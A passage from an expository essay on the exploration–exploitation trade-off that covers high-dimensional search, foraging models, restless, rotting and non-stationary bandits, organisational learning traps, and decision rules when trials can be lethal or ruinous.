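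An engineer can start with one bridge design, change something, and keep the change if it helps, rather than test every possible bridge. The researcher John Wentworth argues that even this method becomes very inefficient in many dimensions. He imagines a slope where one direction leads downhill and all the others are level. Someone who tries a step in each direction in turn wastes half of the steps in two dimensions, but 99.9 per cent of them in a thousand. An engineer who changes parts of a weak bridge at random has the same problem, since most changes won't affect the part that is about to fail.

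Changing everything slightly at once can be more efficient than changing one thing at a time. In a thousand dimensions, a step in a completely random direction moves up or down the slope by about 2.5 per cent of its length on average, compared with 0.1 per cent when trying the directions one at a time. This helps a bacterium swimming towards food, because its effort depends on how far it swims. It helps an engineer much less, because every new design needs its own test, however small the changes are. The engineer also has no obvious way to measure how big a change in a beam's thickness is compared with a change in its grade of steel.

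Evolution explores enormous genomes through blind mutation, but a large population of bacteria can test a huge number of mutations. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to 'Peak' Fitness* (2023) describes a study in which researchers measured the fitness of more than 260,000 variants of one bacterial gene, then modelled how populations would evolve between them. In the model, 75 per cent of populations reached clinically relevant levels of antibiotic resistance, and few got stuck at a low level. This suggests that blind search can succeed, at least within a single gene. It doesn't show that blind search needs few trials, and most companies can't afford to build millions of prototypes and throw nearly all of them away.

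Wentworth's solution is to learn how the system works. An engineer who can calculate which strut will fail first can change that strut and ignore the rest. The calculation also takes effort, but it can replace thousands of rounds of trial and error.

Bayesian optimisation can also direct a search, by fitting a statistical model to the results so far and using it to choose the next trial. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* reports that many researchers thought the usual form of this method would fail beyond about 20 dimensions unless the problem had a simpler hidden structure. Simple versions have since done well on realistic problems with many more dimensions. Wentworth's slope therefore overstates the difficulty of searches in which past trials help to predict new ones. But very large designs remain difficult. MIT News describes a newer method whose developers still listed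 as future work problems with thousands or millions of dimensions, such as designing a naval ship.

### Learning that burns energy

In the basic bandit problem, a gambler who explores still gets whatever the chosen arm pays. An animal that explores burns energy and may find nothing to eat. *The Exploration-Exploitation Dilemma* (Berger-Tal, Nathan and colleagues, 2014) presents a mathematical model of such an animal. In the model, knowledge helps the animal find food, but each further bit helps less than the last. Learning and staying alive both use energy, and the animal gradually forgets what it has learned. The paper calculates how much the animal should learn at each age to have as much energy as possible at the end of its life.

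The best strategy went through the same sequence of phases for all the values they tried, though some phases could be very short or disappear:

1. The animal knows nothing, puts everything into learning and lives off its reserves.
2. It eats just enough to stay at the minimum it needs and uses the rest of its energy to learn more.
3. It learns only enough to replace what it forgets.
4. Near the end of its life, it stops learning and uses what it knows.

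The first phase depends on how much energy the animal has stored. In the model, it starts with 5.5 units and needs at least 5 to survive, so it can use only half a unit before it must start finding food. Berger-Tal and colleagues compare this with a new company living on its investors' money. An animal or company with larger reserves can learn for longer, and so does better later.

An animal with a short life should learn less, because it has less time to use its knowledge. A longer life justifies more learning, but only until more knowledge would add too little to the food supply to be worth the energy, however long the animal will live. Knowledge that quickly goes out of date is also worth less, so an animal in a rapidly changing environment may do better to learn less.

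The model is built on the assumption that learning uses energy, so it isn't evidence that this is true of real animals. Some evidence comes from the glass knifefish, *Eigenmannia virescens*, which senses its surroundings with a weak electric field. It likes to hide in a narrow shelter, and if the shelter moves, the fish swims back and forth to stay inside. It also makes extra movements that help it sense where the shelter is. *Sensory Cues Modulate Smooth Pursuit and Active Sensing Movements* describes such behaviour as using energy for sensing.

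The fish make more of these movements when they have less information. In *Tuning movement for sensing in an uncertain world*, researchers kept the fish in the dark and disrupted their electric sense with a jamming signal. When the jamming weakened their sensory signal, the fish moved around more. *Mode switching in organisms for solving explore-versus-exploit problems* (Biswas, Lamperski and colleagues, 2023) found that the fish switched between slow movements that kept them in the shelter and fast ones that gathered information. With better sensory cues, they made fewer fast movements. The same pattern appeared in ten species, from amoebae to humans.

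These experiments show that animals move more when they need information, and movement takes energy. They don't show how much of an animal's total energy use goes to this extra movement. Biswas and colleagues report that a mathematical strategy based on the fish's behaviour used less energy than a standard method of constant probing, but this is not a measurement of the fish's metabolism.

### Does a long future make exploring cheap?

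A longer future strengthens the case for exploring, as long as no experiment can end the series. In the example with two treatments, a doctor who settles on the worse one for 10,000 patients loses 1,000 cures, while the Lai–Robbins formula estimates that finding the better one loses about 45. With a million patients, the losses are 100,000 and 68 cures, so the loss per patient from exploring falls almost to zero.

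But exploring can be a good investment and still be expensive. A longer future justifies a larger immediate loss. At a discount factor of 0.99, the doctor should try a treatment she knows nothing about over one that she knows cures 86 per cent of patients. This lowers the first patient's expected chance of a cure by 36 percentage points, and there is an 86 per cent chance that the new treatment is worse. The trial is worthwhile only because, if the new treatment turns out to be better, she can use it on many later patients.

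She also takes losses before she benefits. Regret grows fastest at the beginning, when she knows least, and the animal in Berger-Tal and colleagues' paper has to live on stored energy during its first phase. A company may be right that an experiment would repay its cost ten times over within 20 years and still run out of money in the second year.

Having more time also doesn't help much with a blind search through many dimensions. If a company has twice as long to test every version of a product, it can consider only one more yes-or-no feature.

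## When is sticking with the known option unsafe?

A longer future strengthens the case for exploring, and it also gives a familiar option more chances to go wrong. Suppose a machine has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing disastrously each time someone uses it. A single use is very safe, but over 1,000 uses the chance of at least one disaster is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 per cent. Someone who uses the machine once a day will reach 1,000 uses in less than three years.

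A clean record is little reassurance when the risk of disaster is 0.1 per cent per use. After 100 uses, nine in ten users of the machine will have had no disaster, and after 1,000 uses, 37 per cent still will have had none. It would take almost 3,000 uses without a disaster to rule out a 0.1 per cent risk at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

People may become more confident as the clean record gets longer. *The Myopia of Learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) argues that experience probably makes nuclear safety engineers overconfident, because hardly any of them ever see a major accident. Promotion makes this worse. If 100 managers each run the machine 500 times, about 61 will never have a disaster. An organisation that promotes those 61 will have leaders who all think the machine is safe, though they ran the same risk as the other 39.

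Over a long enough period, a risky experiment can be safer than a familiar routine. Suppose an old machine has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing disastrously each time it is used. A new machine has a 5 per cent chance of failing disastrously on its first use, but if it survives that, it will never fail. Someone who needs a machine 1,000 times faces a total risk of 5 per cent with the new machine and 63 per cent with the old one. Keeping the old machine is safer only for someone who needs it 51 times or fewer.

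This calculation assumes that every use carries a new risk, as crossing a busy road does. Other risks depend on a fact that people largely learn from the first few uses, such as whether a berry is poisonous. If a village has eaten the berry for generations and nobody has fallen ill, it probably isn't poisonous, and eating it again adds almost no risk. In such cases the familiar option is safer than an unknown one.

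### Options that change while nobody is looking

The basic bandit problem assumes that each arm's average payoff never changes. Gittins and Jones allowed an arm to change when the gambler plays it, but the others must stay the same until she plays them. Real options also change while people are choosing others. A restaurant may hire a better chef while the diner is eating somewhere else.

In the late 1980s, the mathematician Peter Whittle studied a version of the problem with options that can change even while unused, which he called "restless bandits". Niño-Mora (2023) explains in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* that the Gittins rule is generally no longer optimal in this version. Finding the best strategy is "PSPACE-hard" even if every change is predictable, so there is almost certainly no efficient method for solving every case.

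Whittle's approximate solution gives each option an index, as Gittins did, and the chooser picks the option with the highest index. An option's index is the subsidy for leaving it alone that would make her equally happy to use it or leave it. Some restless options have no such index, because a larger subsidy can make her want to use an option she would otherwise have left alone. If unused options don't change and later payoffs count for less, Whittle's index is the same as Gittins's.

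How often she should check an alternative depends on how far behind it was and how fast payoffs change. Slivkins and Upfal, in *Adapting to a Changing Environment*, study options whose average payoffs drift at random between 0 and 1. If a payoff typically moves by $\sigma$ in one round, it moves by about $\sigma\sqrt{t}$ in $t$ rounds, because many of the steps cancel out. In one version of their problem, the player also learns the current average payoff of the option she just used. Their strategy uses the current favourite at least every other round and rechecks another option once it could have drifted far enough to catch up.

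Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.01. An option that was 0.1 behind the favourite when the player last saw it could plausibly have caught up after about 100 rounds, and one that was 0.3 behind after about 900. Slivkins and Upfal add a safety margin, so their checks come sooner. The player can ignore a bad option for a long time but eventually has to check it again.

The average loss from exploring becomes negligible in the long run when payoffs are fixed, but not when they drift. Slivkins and Upfal prove that with $k$ drifting options, the average loss per round is at least proportional to $k\sigma^2$, whatever the player does. The two best options are sometimes so close that a single random step decides which is better, and the player can't predict that step.

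Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, make no assumption about how payoffs change, but limit the total change over $T$ rounds to a "variation budget" $V$. They compare the gambler with someone who always knows which of the $K$ arms is currently best. In the worst case, her regret is at least proportional to

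$$(KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

If payoffs never change, she can keep her worst-case regret to around $\sqrt{T}$. This is larger than Lai and Robbins's logarithm because the worst case includes gaps between the arms that are especially hard to detect in $T$ rounds. For a million rounds, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000.

In the proof, a new best arm is drawn at random every $D$ rounds and has an advantage of about $1/\sqrt{D}$. This is too small for the gambler to detect reliably in $D$ rounds, so she loses about $\sqrt{D}$ each time and $T/\sqrt{D}$ in total. More frequent changes would increase her loss but use up the variation budget faster. For a fixed number of arms, the smallest $D$ the budget allows is about $(T/V)^{2/3}$, which makes the total loss about $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

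If the budget grows in proportion to $T$, so does the gambler's regret. Regret can also grow in proportion to $T$ for someone who plays one arm throughout, even if it is the best single arm over the whole period.

When conditions change, old observations become misleading, which is a reason to look again. But new observations will also go out of date, so the animal in Berger-Tal and colleagues' model may do better to learn less.

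People seem to cope at least moderately well with options whose payoffs change over time. In *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks*, 258 people chose repeatedly between two decks of cards and did better than chance. They had been told that the proportion of aces in each deck would change.

Someone who sticks with one option will notice if it gets worse, but not if another option gets better. An improvement elsewhere doesn't by itself make the familiar option dangerous. A diner who misses a better restaurant still gets her usual meal, but a firm that misses a better technology may lose its customers to a rival.

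### Options that wear out with use

A familiar option can get worse with use. As a bird eats the berries on a bush, it has to search longer for each one. In 1976, the ecologist Eric Charnov published the marginal value theorem, which gives a rule for when the bird should leave.

Suppose every bush yields 10 berries in the first minute, then 8, 6, 4 and 2, and is then empty. Flying to the next bush takes four minutes. The table gives the bird's average intake, including the flight time.

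| Minutes at each bush | Berries eaten | Berries per minute, including the flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 18 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 24 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 28 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 3.3 |

The bird should leave after four minutes, even though the bush still has berries, because another minute there would yield only 2 berries and the bird averages 3.5 a minute by moving on. If the next bush were only two minutes away, it should leave after three minutes.

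If $g(t)$ is the food a bird has gathered after $t$ minutes in a patch and $s$ is the travel time, it should leave at the time $t^*$ when

$$g'(t^*) = \frac{g(t^*)}{t^* + s}.$$

The left side is the rate at which the bird is finding food now, and the right side is its average rate over the whole trip. A bird that stays in an empty bush because it has always found food there will starve.

But moving on can be exploitation, by the definition used here. The theorem assumes that the bird already knows how good other patches are on average and how long it takes to reach them, so it leaves because another bush looks better given what it knows. The mistake would be to repeat a choice after it has stopped being the best one.

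A similar result holds for "rotting bandits", whose arms can lose value each time someone plays them. According to *Rotting Bandits Are No Harder Than Stochastic Ones*, Heidari and colleagues showed that if payoffs have no random noise, a gambler can do nearly as well as possible by always playing the arm that paid most the last time she played it. Exploitation works well here because the gambler sees any decline immediately and can respond on her next play.

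### How cheap routines become traps

Other options improve with use, which makes them harder to leave. They are also evidence against the claim that exploitation is expensive. Repeating a habit takes little thought, and a gambler who plays the same slot machine again doesn't need to invest in anything new. Levinthal and March note that in manufacturing, the cost of making each item falls as a factory makes more.

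The two researchers describe how this can lead to a "success trap". An organisation gets better at whatever it does most, so it does even more of it, and every alternative looks worse by comparison. Suppose a firm earns 7 per batch with its old process, while a new process would earn 5 at first and 9 once the workers had mastered it. If the firm judges the new process by its first few batches, it will keep the old one, and each improvement to the old one will make switching harder.

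Their example is Ford, which became extremely efficient at making the Model T. The specialisation that kept the car cheap also made it hard to replace, and Ford had to shut its factory for a considerable time when it finally switched to the Model A. But Ford had built the Model T for nearly two decades before this strategy caused serious trouble.

Organisations can also explore too much. In the "failure trap", a new idea fails, so the organisation replaces it with another, which fails too. Levinthal and March argue that this happens because most new ideas are bad, even good ones tend to work poorly until people have practised them, and organisations are slow to lower their expectations. Levinthal and March think too much exploitation is the more common problem, because its results arrive sooner and are easier to interpret.

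They also argue that learning from experience leads organisations to overlook three things:

- **Distant times.** Skills that pay off now can leave an organisation unprepared for later changes. A firm powerful enough to set its industry's standards may get little practice at adapting to anyone else's.
- **Distant places.** What helps one organisation survive may harm the wider system, as when every firm waits to copy the others' discoveries and nobody makes any.
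- **Failures.** As people get better at their work, they fail less often, and they may then expect to succeed at unfamiliar tasks as well.

### March's simulation of an organisation that agrees too soon

March used a computer simulation to study how an organisation can stop learning. His model world has 30 facts, each either +1 or −1. Fifty people start with random beliefs about them, some right, some wrong and some neutral. The organisation also has an official view of each fact, which starts neutral.

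In every period, wherever the official view differs from a person's belief and isn't neutral, that person adopts it with a fixed probability. Meanwhile, the official view moves towards the majority opinion among the people whose beliefs are more accurate than it is. Nobody checks the facts directly. Eventually everyone agrees and learning stops, even if some of the shared beliefs are wrong.

March ran the simulation 80 times for each combination of settings. The organisation learned most when the official view changed quickly but people were slow to adopt it. Slow learners kept their unusual beliefs for longer, which gave the organisation time to pick up the correct ones. A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a group in which everyone learned at the mixture's average speed. But the fast learners in the mixture gained most, so nobody had a personal incentive to be slow.

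Moderate staff turnover also improved the official view when people adopted that view quickly. Newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they sometimes knew things the organisation didn't. When people adopted the official view slowly, turnover made it worse, because people left before they had learned much.

Staff turnover mattered most when the facts could change. In one test, each fact had a 2 per cent chance of reversing each period. Without turnover, the official view improved for a while and then became no more accurate than guessing. Even if an organisation started with 30 correct beliefs and never revised them, only about 51 per cent would still be correct after 100 periods. Replacing 10 per cent of the staff each period kept the official view moderately accurate.

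The collapse depends heavily on the assumption that nobody sees the facts. A real company whose beliefs about its customers are wrong will usually notice that its sales are falling. March's model is more relevant to beliefs that everyday results don't test, such as the belief that an emergency plan would work. In *Revisiting James March (1991)*, Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues (2018) found 3,949 journal articles that cited March's paper, but reported that scholars had rarely extended the model.

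### The case for cautious exploitation

Levinthal later challenged the idea that organisations need to explore deliberately. In *Cautious Exploitation*, Levinthal and Schliesmann (2025) simulated organisations choosing among 100 options over 100 periods. Each option had its own fixed chance of success, and the average chance was 50 per cent. Unlike the people in March's model, these organisations saw the result of every choice.

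The researchers separately varied how much an organisation changed its opinion of an option after each result and how often it chose an option other than the one it rated highest. They tested each combination on 10,000 different sets of options.

Organisations did best when they changed their opinions slowly and always chose the option they rated highest. They earned about 21 per cent less than they would have by using the best option every time. The shortfall was largest, at about 44 per cent, for organisations that changed their opinions just as slowly but explored a lot. It was about 32 per cent for those that changed their opinions very quickly, however much they explored.

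The cautious exploiters won even though they typically tried only seven or eight of the 100 options and were more likely to get stuck with a poor one. The slow learners who explored most tried about 60. But when these explorers were using one of the ten best options near the end, they chose it again in the next period only about 5 per cent of the time, while the cautious exploiters almost always did.

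An organisation that always chose the highest-rated option still did some searching. Every option starts with a rating of 0.5. In the slowest setting, a success moves the rating a tenth of the way towards 1, and a failure moves it a tenth of the way towards 0. If the first try fails, the rating falls to 0.45, so the organisation moves on to something untried. After ten successes in a row, the rating is 0.83, and it takes five failures in a row to bring it below 0.5 and make the organisation switch.

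The advantage was much smaller in some other versions. With ten options, cautious exploiters lost about 11 per cent, while organisations that rated each option by its average result and explored a moderate amount lost about 12 per cent. Cautious exploitation also remained competitive when payoffs changed during the simulation. In the most unstable setting, cautious exploiters lost about 31 per cent, and learning somewhat faster reduced this only to about 30 per cent.

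Moderate exploration was better when a single trial revealed exactly how good an option was. In that case, an organisation that always chooses the highest-rated option stops searching once it finds one worth more than 0.5. Given the spread of options in the simulation, that option is worth about 0.69 on average, while the best of the 100 is worth about 0.95. Levinthal and Schliesmann compare this problem to Edison's search for a light-bulb filament, where it was easy to see whether a material worked but there were a great many materials to try.

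The simulation also compares exploitation with a fairly crude kind of exploration. The explorers sometimes picked lower-rated options at random, whereas Lai and Robbins's strategy favours the options about which least is known. A more selective explorer might have learned as much from fewer trials.

Nothing disastrous can happen to these organisations either. An organisation that fails earns nothing for one period and can always try again. Changing opinions slowly makes sense in that setting, because a single failure may just be bad luck. But it would be a poor response to a near miss at a chemical plant, where the next failure could be much worse.

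## What changes when the next step can be lethal?

The arguments for exploring so far assume that someone who tries something bad can go back to what she had before. A diner who has a bad meal can return to her favourite restaurant, and a company whose drug fails can test another. A lethal step takes away the known option too, so the loss includes everything that option would have provided later.

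### A rule for one trial

Suppose a forager has $H$ days left, and her usual diet is worth $s$ a day. She finds an unfamiliar mushroom. With probability $q$, it is better than her usual food and adds $\Delta$ to the value of every remaining day. With probability $d$, it kills her at once. Otherwise it makes her ill, she loses $c$ once, and she goes back to her usual diet.

If she leaves the mushroom alone, she gets $sH$. If she tries it, she can expect

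$$q(s+\Delta)H + (1-q-d)(sH-c).$$

She should try it if this is more than $sH$, which simplifies to

$$q\Delta H > (1-q-d)c + dsH.$$

The left side is her expected gain from finding a better food. The right side is her expected loss from falling ill plus her expected loss from dying.

If the mushroom can't kill her, the last term disappears. The right side is then fixed while the left side grows with $H$, so a long enough future always justifies the trial. But if it can kill her, the right side grows with $H$ too. When $H$ is large, the illness hardly matters and the condition becomes $q\Delta > ds$. This condition doesn't depend on the number of days, so a longer future alone no longer favours exploring.

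The table shows how many days she needs if $s = 1$, $\Delta = 0.5$, $q = 0.1$ and $c = 1$.

| Chance that the mushroom kills her | Try it if she has more than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18 days |
| 1% | 22 days |
| 2% | 29 days |
| 3% | 43 days |
| 4% | 86 days |
| 5% or more | never |

When the risk is above 5 per cent, trying the mushroom becomes a worse choice the more days she has left. At 6 per cent, she loses about 1.8 on average by trying it if she has 100 days left, and about 10.8 if she has 1,000.

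Dividing $q\Delta > ds$ by $qs$ gives $d/q < \Delta/s$. A mushroom that could make her life 50 per cent better has to be more than twice as likely to help her as to kill her, and one that could make it 1 per cent better has to be more than 100 times as likely. The second case is more realistic because $s$ includes everything she would lose by dying, and food is only part of that.

A long future can even be a reason not to explore, if success brings a single prize instead of a lasting improvement. Suppose the forager has a 10 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 5 and a 1 per cent chance of dying, and otherwise neither gains nor loses anything. With $H$ days left, she gains 0.5 on average from the prize and loses $0.01H$ on average from the risk of death, so she should take the gamble only if she has fewer than 50 days left.

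### Is any chance of death acceptable?

The rule treats death as a large but finite loss, and some people reject that. In a 1998 experiment discussed in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks* (Blasco and Chichilnisky, 2016), Olivier Chanel asked people to imagine a billion identical pills, one of which was deadly, and offered them an imaginary $220,000 to swallow a pill. About half refused.

If these people simply weighed the money against the chance of losing their lives, they must have valued their lives at more than $220 trillion. The estimates of the value of a life that Blasco and Chichilnisky cite range from $1.7 million to $7 million. Even at $7 million, a one-in-a-billion risk of death is worth less than a cent.

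Strong risk aversion could explain some of the refusals, but some people said they would refuse however small the chance of death was. Standard expected utility theory can't explain this. As the chance of death approaches zero, the offer becomes almost the same as free money, so anyone who prefers more money to less should accept once the chance is small enough.

Chichilnisky's alternative formula gives catastrophes some weight however improbable they are. If a life is worth $3 million, someone who puts more than about 7 per cent of the weight on the catastrophe will refuse the pill no matter how small the risk.

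This is poor advice, though it may describe how some people feel. Someone who followed it consistently would also refuse to cross a road to collect the $220,000. Every option, including staying at home, carries some risk of death, so someone who accepted no extra risk for any gain could only choose whatever was least likely to kill her. The answers are also weak evidence of what people would do, because they lost nothing by refusing imaginary money.

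### Trying again and again

Suppose the forager has an endless supply of unfamiliar mushrooms, all with the same odds, and keeps trying new ones until she finds a better food or dies. She may succeed on the first try, or on the second after one harmless failure, and so on. Her chance of success before death is

$$q + (1-q-d)q + (1-q-d)^2q + \dots = \frac{q}{q+d}.$$

If each mushroom has a 10 per cent chance of being better and a 1 per cent chance of killing her, she has a 91 per cent chance of finding a better one before one kills her. If both chances are 1 per cent, her chance falls to 50 per cent.

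A mining company can accept 999 failures for each success because no single failure ruins it. If one prospect in a thousand led to a mine and another one in a thousand bankrupted the company, it would have only an even chance of finding a mine before going bankrupt. If no prospect could bankrupt the company, its chance of eventually finding a mine would approach 100 per cent as it tried more prospects. With that risk, the chance can never exceed $q/(q+d)$, where $q$ is the chance that a prospect leads to a mine and $d$ is the chance that it bankrupts the company.

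Persistence doesn't make a bad gamble worthwhile either. If the forager has a very long future, she can ignore the time she spends searching and the harm from illness. Searching until she succeeds or dies is then worth an average of $(s+\Delta)\,q/(q+d)$ a day, while her usual diet is worth $s$. Searching is better only if $q\Delta > ds$, the same condition as for a single trial.

When the options differ, the order in which they are tried matters. ETH Zurich's *Dynamic Programming and Optimal Control* (2009) includes a problem, taken from a textbook by Dimitri Bertsekas, about Theseus trying to escape from the Labyrinth. Each passage may lead out, kill him or be a dead end, in which case he returns and tries another. He has the best chance of escape if he tries the passages in order of $q/d$, the chance of escape divided by the chance of death, starting with the highest.

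Suppose a wide passage has a 50 per cent chance of leading out and a 25 per cent chance of killing him. A narrow one has a 10 per cent chance of leading out and a 1 per cent chance of killing him. The ratio of the chance of escape to the chance of death is 2 for the wide passage and 10 for the narrow one, so he should try the narrow one first, although it will probably be a dead end. His chance of escape is then $0.1 + 0.89 \times 0.5$, or 54.5 per cent, compared with 52.5 per cent if he starts with the wide one.

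To prove the rule, compare two neighbouring passages, $i$ and $j$, in his plan. Trying $i$ first is better if

$$q_i + (1-q_i-d_i)q_j > q_j + (1-q_j-d_j)q_i.$$

Most of the terms cancel, leaving $d_iq_j < d_jq_i$, or $q_i/d_i > q_j/d_j$. Swapping two neighbouring passages can therefore improve any plan that breaks this order. A passage that can't kill him always comes before one that can, however unlikely the safe passage is to lead out. If no passage could kill him, the order would affect how soon he escaped but not whether he did.

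The same reasoning applies when exploitation is dangerous. Weitzman describes a company with one mining machine and several mines, each containing a known amount of gold. The machine may break down for good after any mine. The company should start with the mine that has the most gold per unit of breakdown risk. Suppose one mine holds 100 units of gold with a 50 per cent chance of a breakdown, and another holds 30 with a 10 per cent chance. Starting with the smaller mine yields 120 units on average, compared with 115 if the company starts with the larger one.

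### The two boxes again

Pandora's two boxes show how much being able to go back is worth. Box A holds 50 for certain, box B has a 40 per cent chance of holding 100, and she pays a fee of 5 to open each. Opening B first was worth 62 on average when she could fall back on A.

Now suppose that an empty box B kills her. Starting with B is then worth 35, while opening only A is still worth 45. Opening A and then B is even worse, because she would also lose the 50 from A if B were empty. That plan is worth $-10 + 0.4 \times 100 = 30$, so she should open A and stop.

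If an empty B kills her only some of the time, with probability $f$, starting with B is worth $62 - 27f$. This is more than 45 as long as $f$ is below about 63 per cent. She can accept such a high risk only because nothing in her life except the boxes has any value in this example. If the rest of her life were worth 1,000, $f$ would have to be below 2.7 per cent.

A footnote in Weitzman's paper points out that his rule can include accidents that end the search and destroy every reward. If opening a box causes such an accident with probability $a$, whatever the box contains, its reservation value $z$ solves

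$$c = (1-a)\,\mathbb{E}[\max(X-z,\,0)] - az.$$

The new term, $az$, is the expected loss of a prize worth $z$ that Pandora already has. A 10 per cent chance of an accident lowers B's reservation value from 87.5 to about 67, which is still above A's 45, so she should still open B first. If the chance exceeds about 25 per cent, B's reservation value falls below A's, and she should start with A.

### Ruin through accumulated losses

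A gambler can also be ruined by many small losses. In *Open Problem*, Perotto, Bourgais and colleagues (2019) called this the survival bandit problem and described it as a trade-off between exploration, exploitation and safety. They asked how to define regret for a gambler who wants both high payoffs and a low risk of ruin. *Gambler Bandits and the Regret of Being Ruined* proposes adding the expected loss from ruin to ordinary regret. Riou and colleagues worked out how low a gambler can keep the risk of ruin when she must stop once her budget runs out.

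In their main model, each play wins one unit, loses one unit or changes nothing. Suppose an arm wins with probability $w$ and loses with probability $l$. Let $x$ be the chance that a gambler who keeps playing it will ever fall one unit below her current budget. She may lose the next play, draw and be back where she started, or win and then have to fall two units. Therefore

$$x = l + (1-w-l)x + wx^2.$$

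If wins are more common than losses, the solution is $x = l/w$. To lose a budget of $B$ units, she has to fall by one unit $B$ times, so her chance of ever going bust is $(l/w)^B$. If wins are no more common than losses, she is certain to go bust eventually.

In one of Riou and colleagues' simulations, the gambler starts with nine units and has 20,000 rounds to play the three arms below. The chance of ruin comes from the formula.

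| Arm | Wins | Loses | Average payoff | Chance of ruin if she plays only this arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 50% | 40% | 0.10 | 13.4% |
| Slow | 10% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.2% |
| Losing | 40% | 60% | −0.20 | 100% |

The fast arm has the highest average payoff, but the slow arm is much safer. A gambler who knew all this could play the slow arm until she had 30 units, which would take about 420 rounds, and then switch to the fast one. She would earn about 1,970 on average, compared with about 1,730 from playing the fast arm throughout and about 1,000 from the slow one.

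### The budget rule

The gambler doesn't know which arm is which. Riou and colleagues propose that she divide her budget among the arms and stop playing any arm once she has lost its share. With nine units and three arms, each arm gets three.

She then goes bust only if she loses the shares she set aside for all three arms. She loses the fast arm's share with probability $0.8^3$ and the slow arm's with probability $0.5^3$, and she is certain to lose the losing arm's share if she plays it long enough. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 6.4 per cent chance of ruin. This is far above the 0.2 per cent she could achieve if she knew which arm was slow, but less than half the risk of playing only the fast arm.

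As long as she keeps to the shares, the order in which she plays the arms doesn't affect her chance of ruin. Each arm would produce the same series of wins and losses no matter when she played it, and she survives if at least one arm's running total never falls three units below its starting point. So she can choose the order that earns her the most.

### Why no strategy is always best

In the ordinary bandit problem, a gambler can recover from a bad start. Suppose one arm wins 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, and she wins or loses one unit on each play. If she starts with the worse arm and switches after one round, she ends up with 0.6 units less on average than if she had started with the better one.

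The same mistake does far more harm if she has only one unit. Playing the better arm throughout gives her an 89 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely, compared with 59 per cent if she plays the worse arm once and then switches. Over a million rounds, that one play of the worse arm leaves her about 237,000 units worse off on average.

She has to choose her first arm without knowing which is better. Whatever her strategy, there is some set of arms for which another strategy would have done much better. Riou and colleagues prove that this shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

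They therefore look for a "Pareto-optimal" strategy, meaning that no other strategy does better for some sets of arms without doing worse for others. The budget rule is Pareto-optimal for the risk of ruin.

But the standard is weak, because uneven shares also meet it. The gambler's risk of ruin is 0.6 per cent if she gives seven of her nine units to the slow arm and one to each of the others, but 10.5 per cent if she gives the seven to the fast arm. Both splits are Pareto-optimal, since each would do better than the other for some sets of arms. She needs some prior knowledge of the arms to choose between the two splits.

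### Exploit, explore, exploit

Under the budget rule, there is a 51 per cent chance that the fast arm will lose its three units at some point and the gambler will abandon it for good, even though it is the most profitable arm. She would survive, but earn half as much per round from the slow arm.

Riou and colleagues solve this by having her follow the budget rule at first, then start again once her budget has grown enough. She divides the larger sum among all the arms, including those she had dropped, and repeats this as her budget continues to grow. She can then test an arm for much longer before it uses up its share.

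This produces three phases. First she exploits, favouring arms that seem to be keeping her alive while she builds a reserve. Then she explores more freely to find the arm with the highest average payoff, and finally she exploits that arm. If her reserve exceeds the number of rounds left, she can't run out before the game ends, and the rest of the game is an ordinary bandit problem.

The animal in Berger-Tal and colleagues' model has to explore first, because it can't find food until it has learned something. The gambler, by contrast, can earn money from an arm that happens to be good before she knows much about the others.

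The recommended setting is very cautious. In the example, the gambler waits until her nine units have grown to 810, which would take about 16,000 of the 20,000 rounds if she played only the slow arm. A reserve of only 30 would reduce the fast arm's risk of ruin to about 0.1 per cent, but she can't know this without knowing the arm's odds.

### When good exploration makes up for ruin

Riou and colleagues ran each strategy 200 times on the three arms. Thompson sampling, which picks each arm in proportion to how likely it seems to be the best, went bust in 30 per cent of the runs. A strategy like Lai and Robbins's, which favours the arm with the highest plausible average, went bust in 10 per cent. The budget rule alone went bust in 5.5 per cent, and the version with restarts in 4.5 per cent. Those last two figures represent only 11 and 9 runs, so the difference between them could easily be chance.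 But the version with restarts also had the lowest regret.

The budget rule without restarts went bust less often than Thompson sampling but did not always beat it. The table compares them on three other sets of arms, again with nine units and 20,000 rounds. The total payoffs are rough estimates based on the arms' average payoffs, how long Thompson sampling survived, and the budget rule's formulas.

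| Average payoffs of the two best arms | Ruin rate, Thompson sampling | Ruin rate, budget rule | Difference | Total payoff, Thompson sampling | Total payoff, budget rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 and 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 | up to 210 | 250 |
| 0.08 and 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.22 | up to 1,120 | 1,080 |
| 0.10 and 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.11 | up to 1,640 | 1,380 |

By Riou and colleagues' measure of regret, the budget rule did much better on the first set, the two were about equal on the second, and Thompson sampling did better on the third. Riou and colleagues conclude that good exploration can sometimes "compensate for frequent ruins". On the third set, Thompson sampling ran out of budget more than twice as often, but when it survived, it usually found the best arm. The budget rule often got stuck with an arm that returned half as much.

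A larger starting budget also reduces the need for caution. With 30 units instead of nine, Thompson sampling went bust in only 1 per cent of runs on the second set of arms and had the lowest regret. But with 30 units on another set, where the best arm averaged only 0.01 per round, Thompson sampling went bust in 76 per cent of runs and the budget rule in 50 per cent.

These comparisons count ruin only as the loss of later payoffs. That may suit an investor gambling with spare money, but not one who would also lose her home. A gambler can account for such further losses by subtracting a penalty from a strategy's expected payoff. The penalty is the chance of ruin multiplied by a number that reflects how much she wants to avoid it. On the third set of arms, Thompson sampling earned up to 260 units more than the budget rule, but its chance of ruin was 11 percentage points higher. The budget rule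 would be the better choice if ruin were as bad as losing roughly 2,400 units on top of the later payoffs.

To use such a penalty, the gambler has to estimate her chance of ruin as she plays. One way is bootstrapping, where she draws repeatedly from an arm's past payoffs to simulate many possible futures, then counts how many end in ruin. But a simple bootstrap can't produce a loss she hasn't yet seen. If an arm has won all five times she has played it, every simulated future contains only wins.

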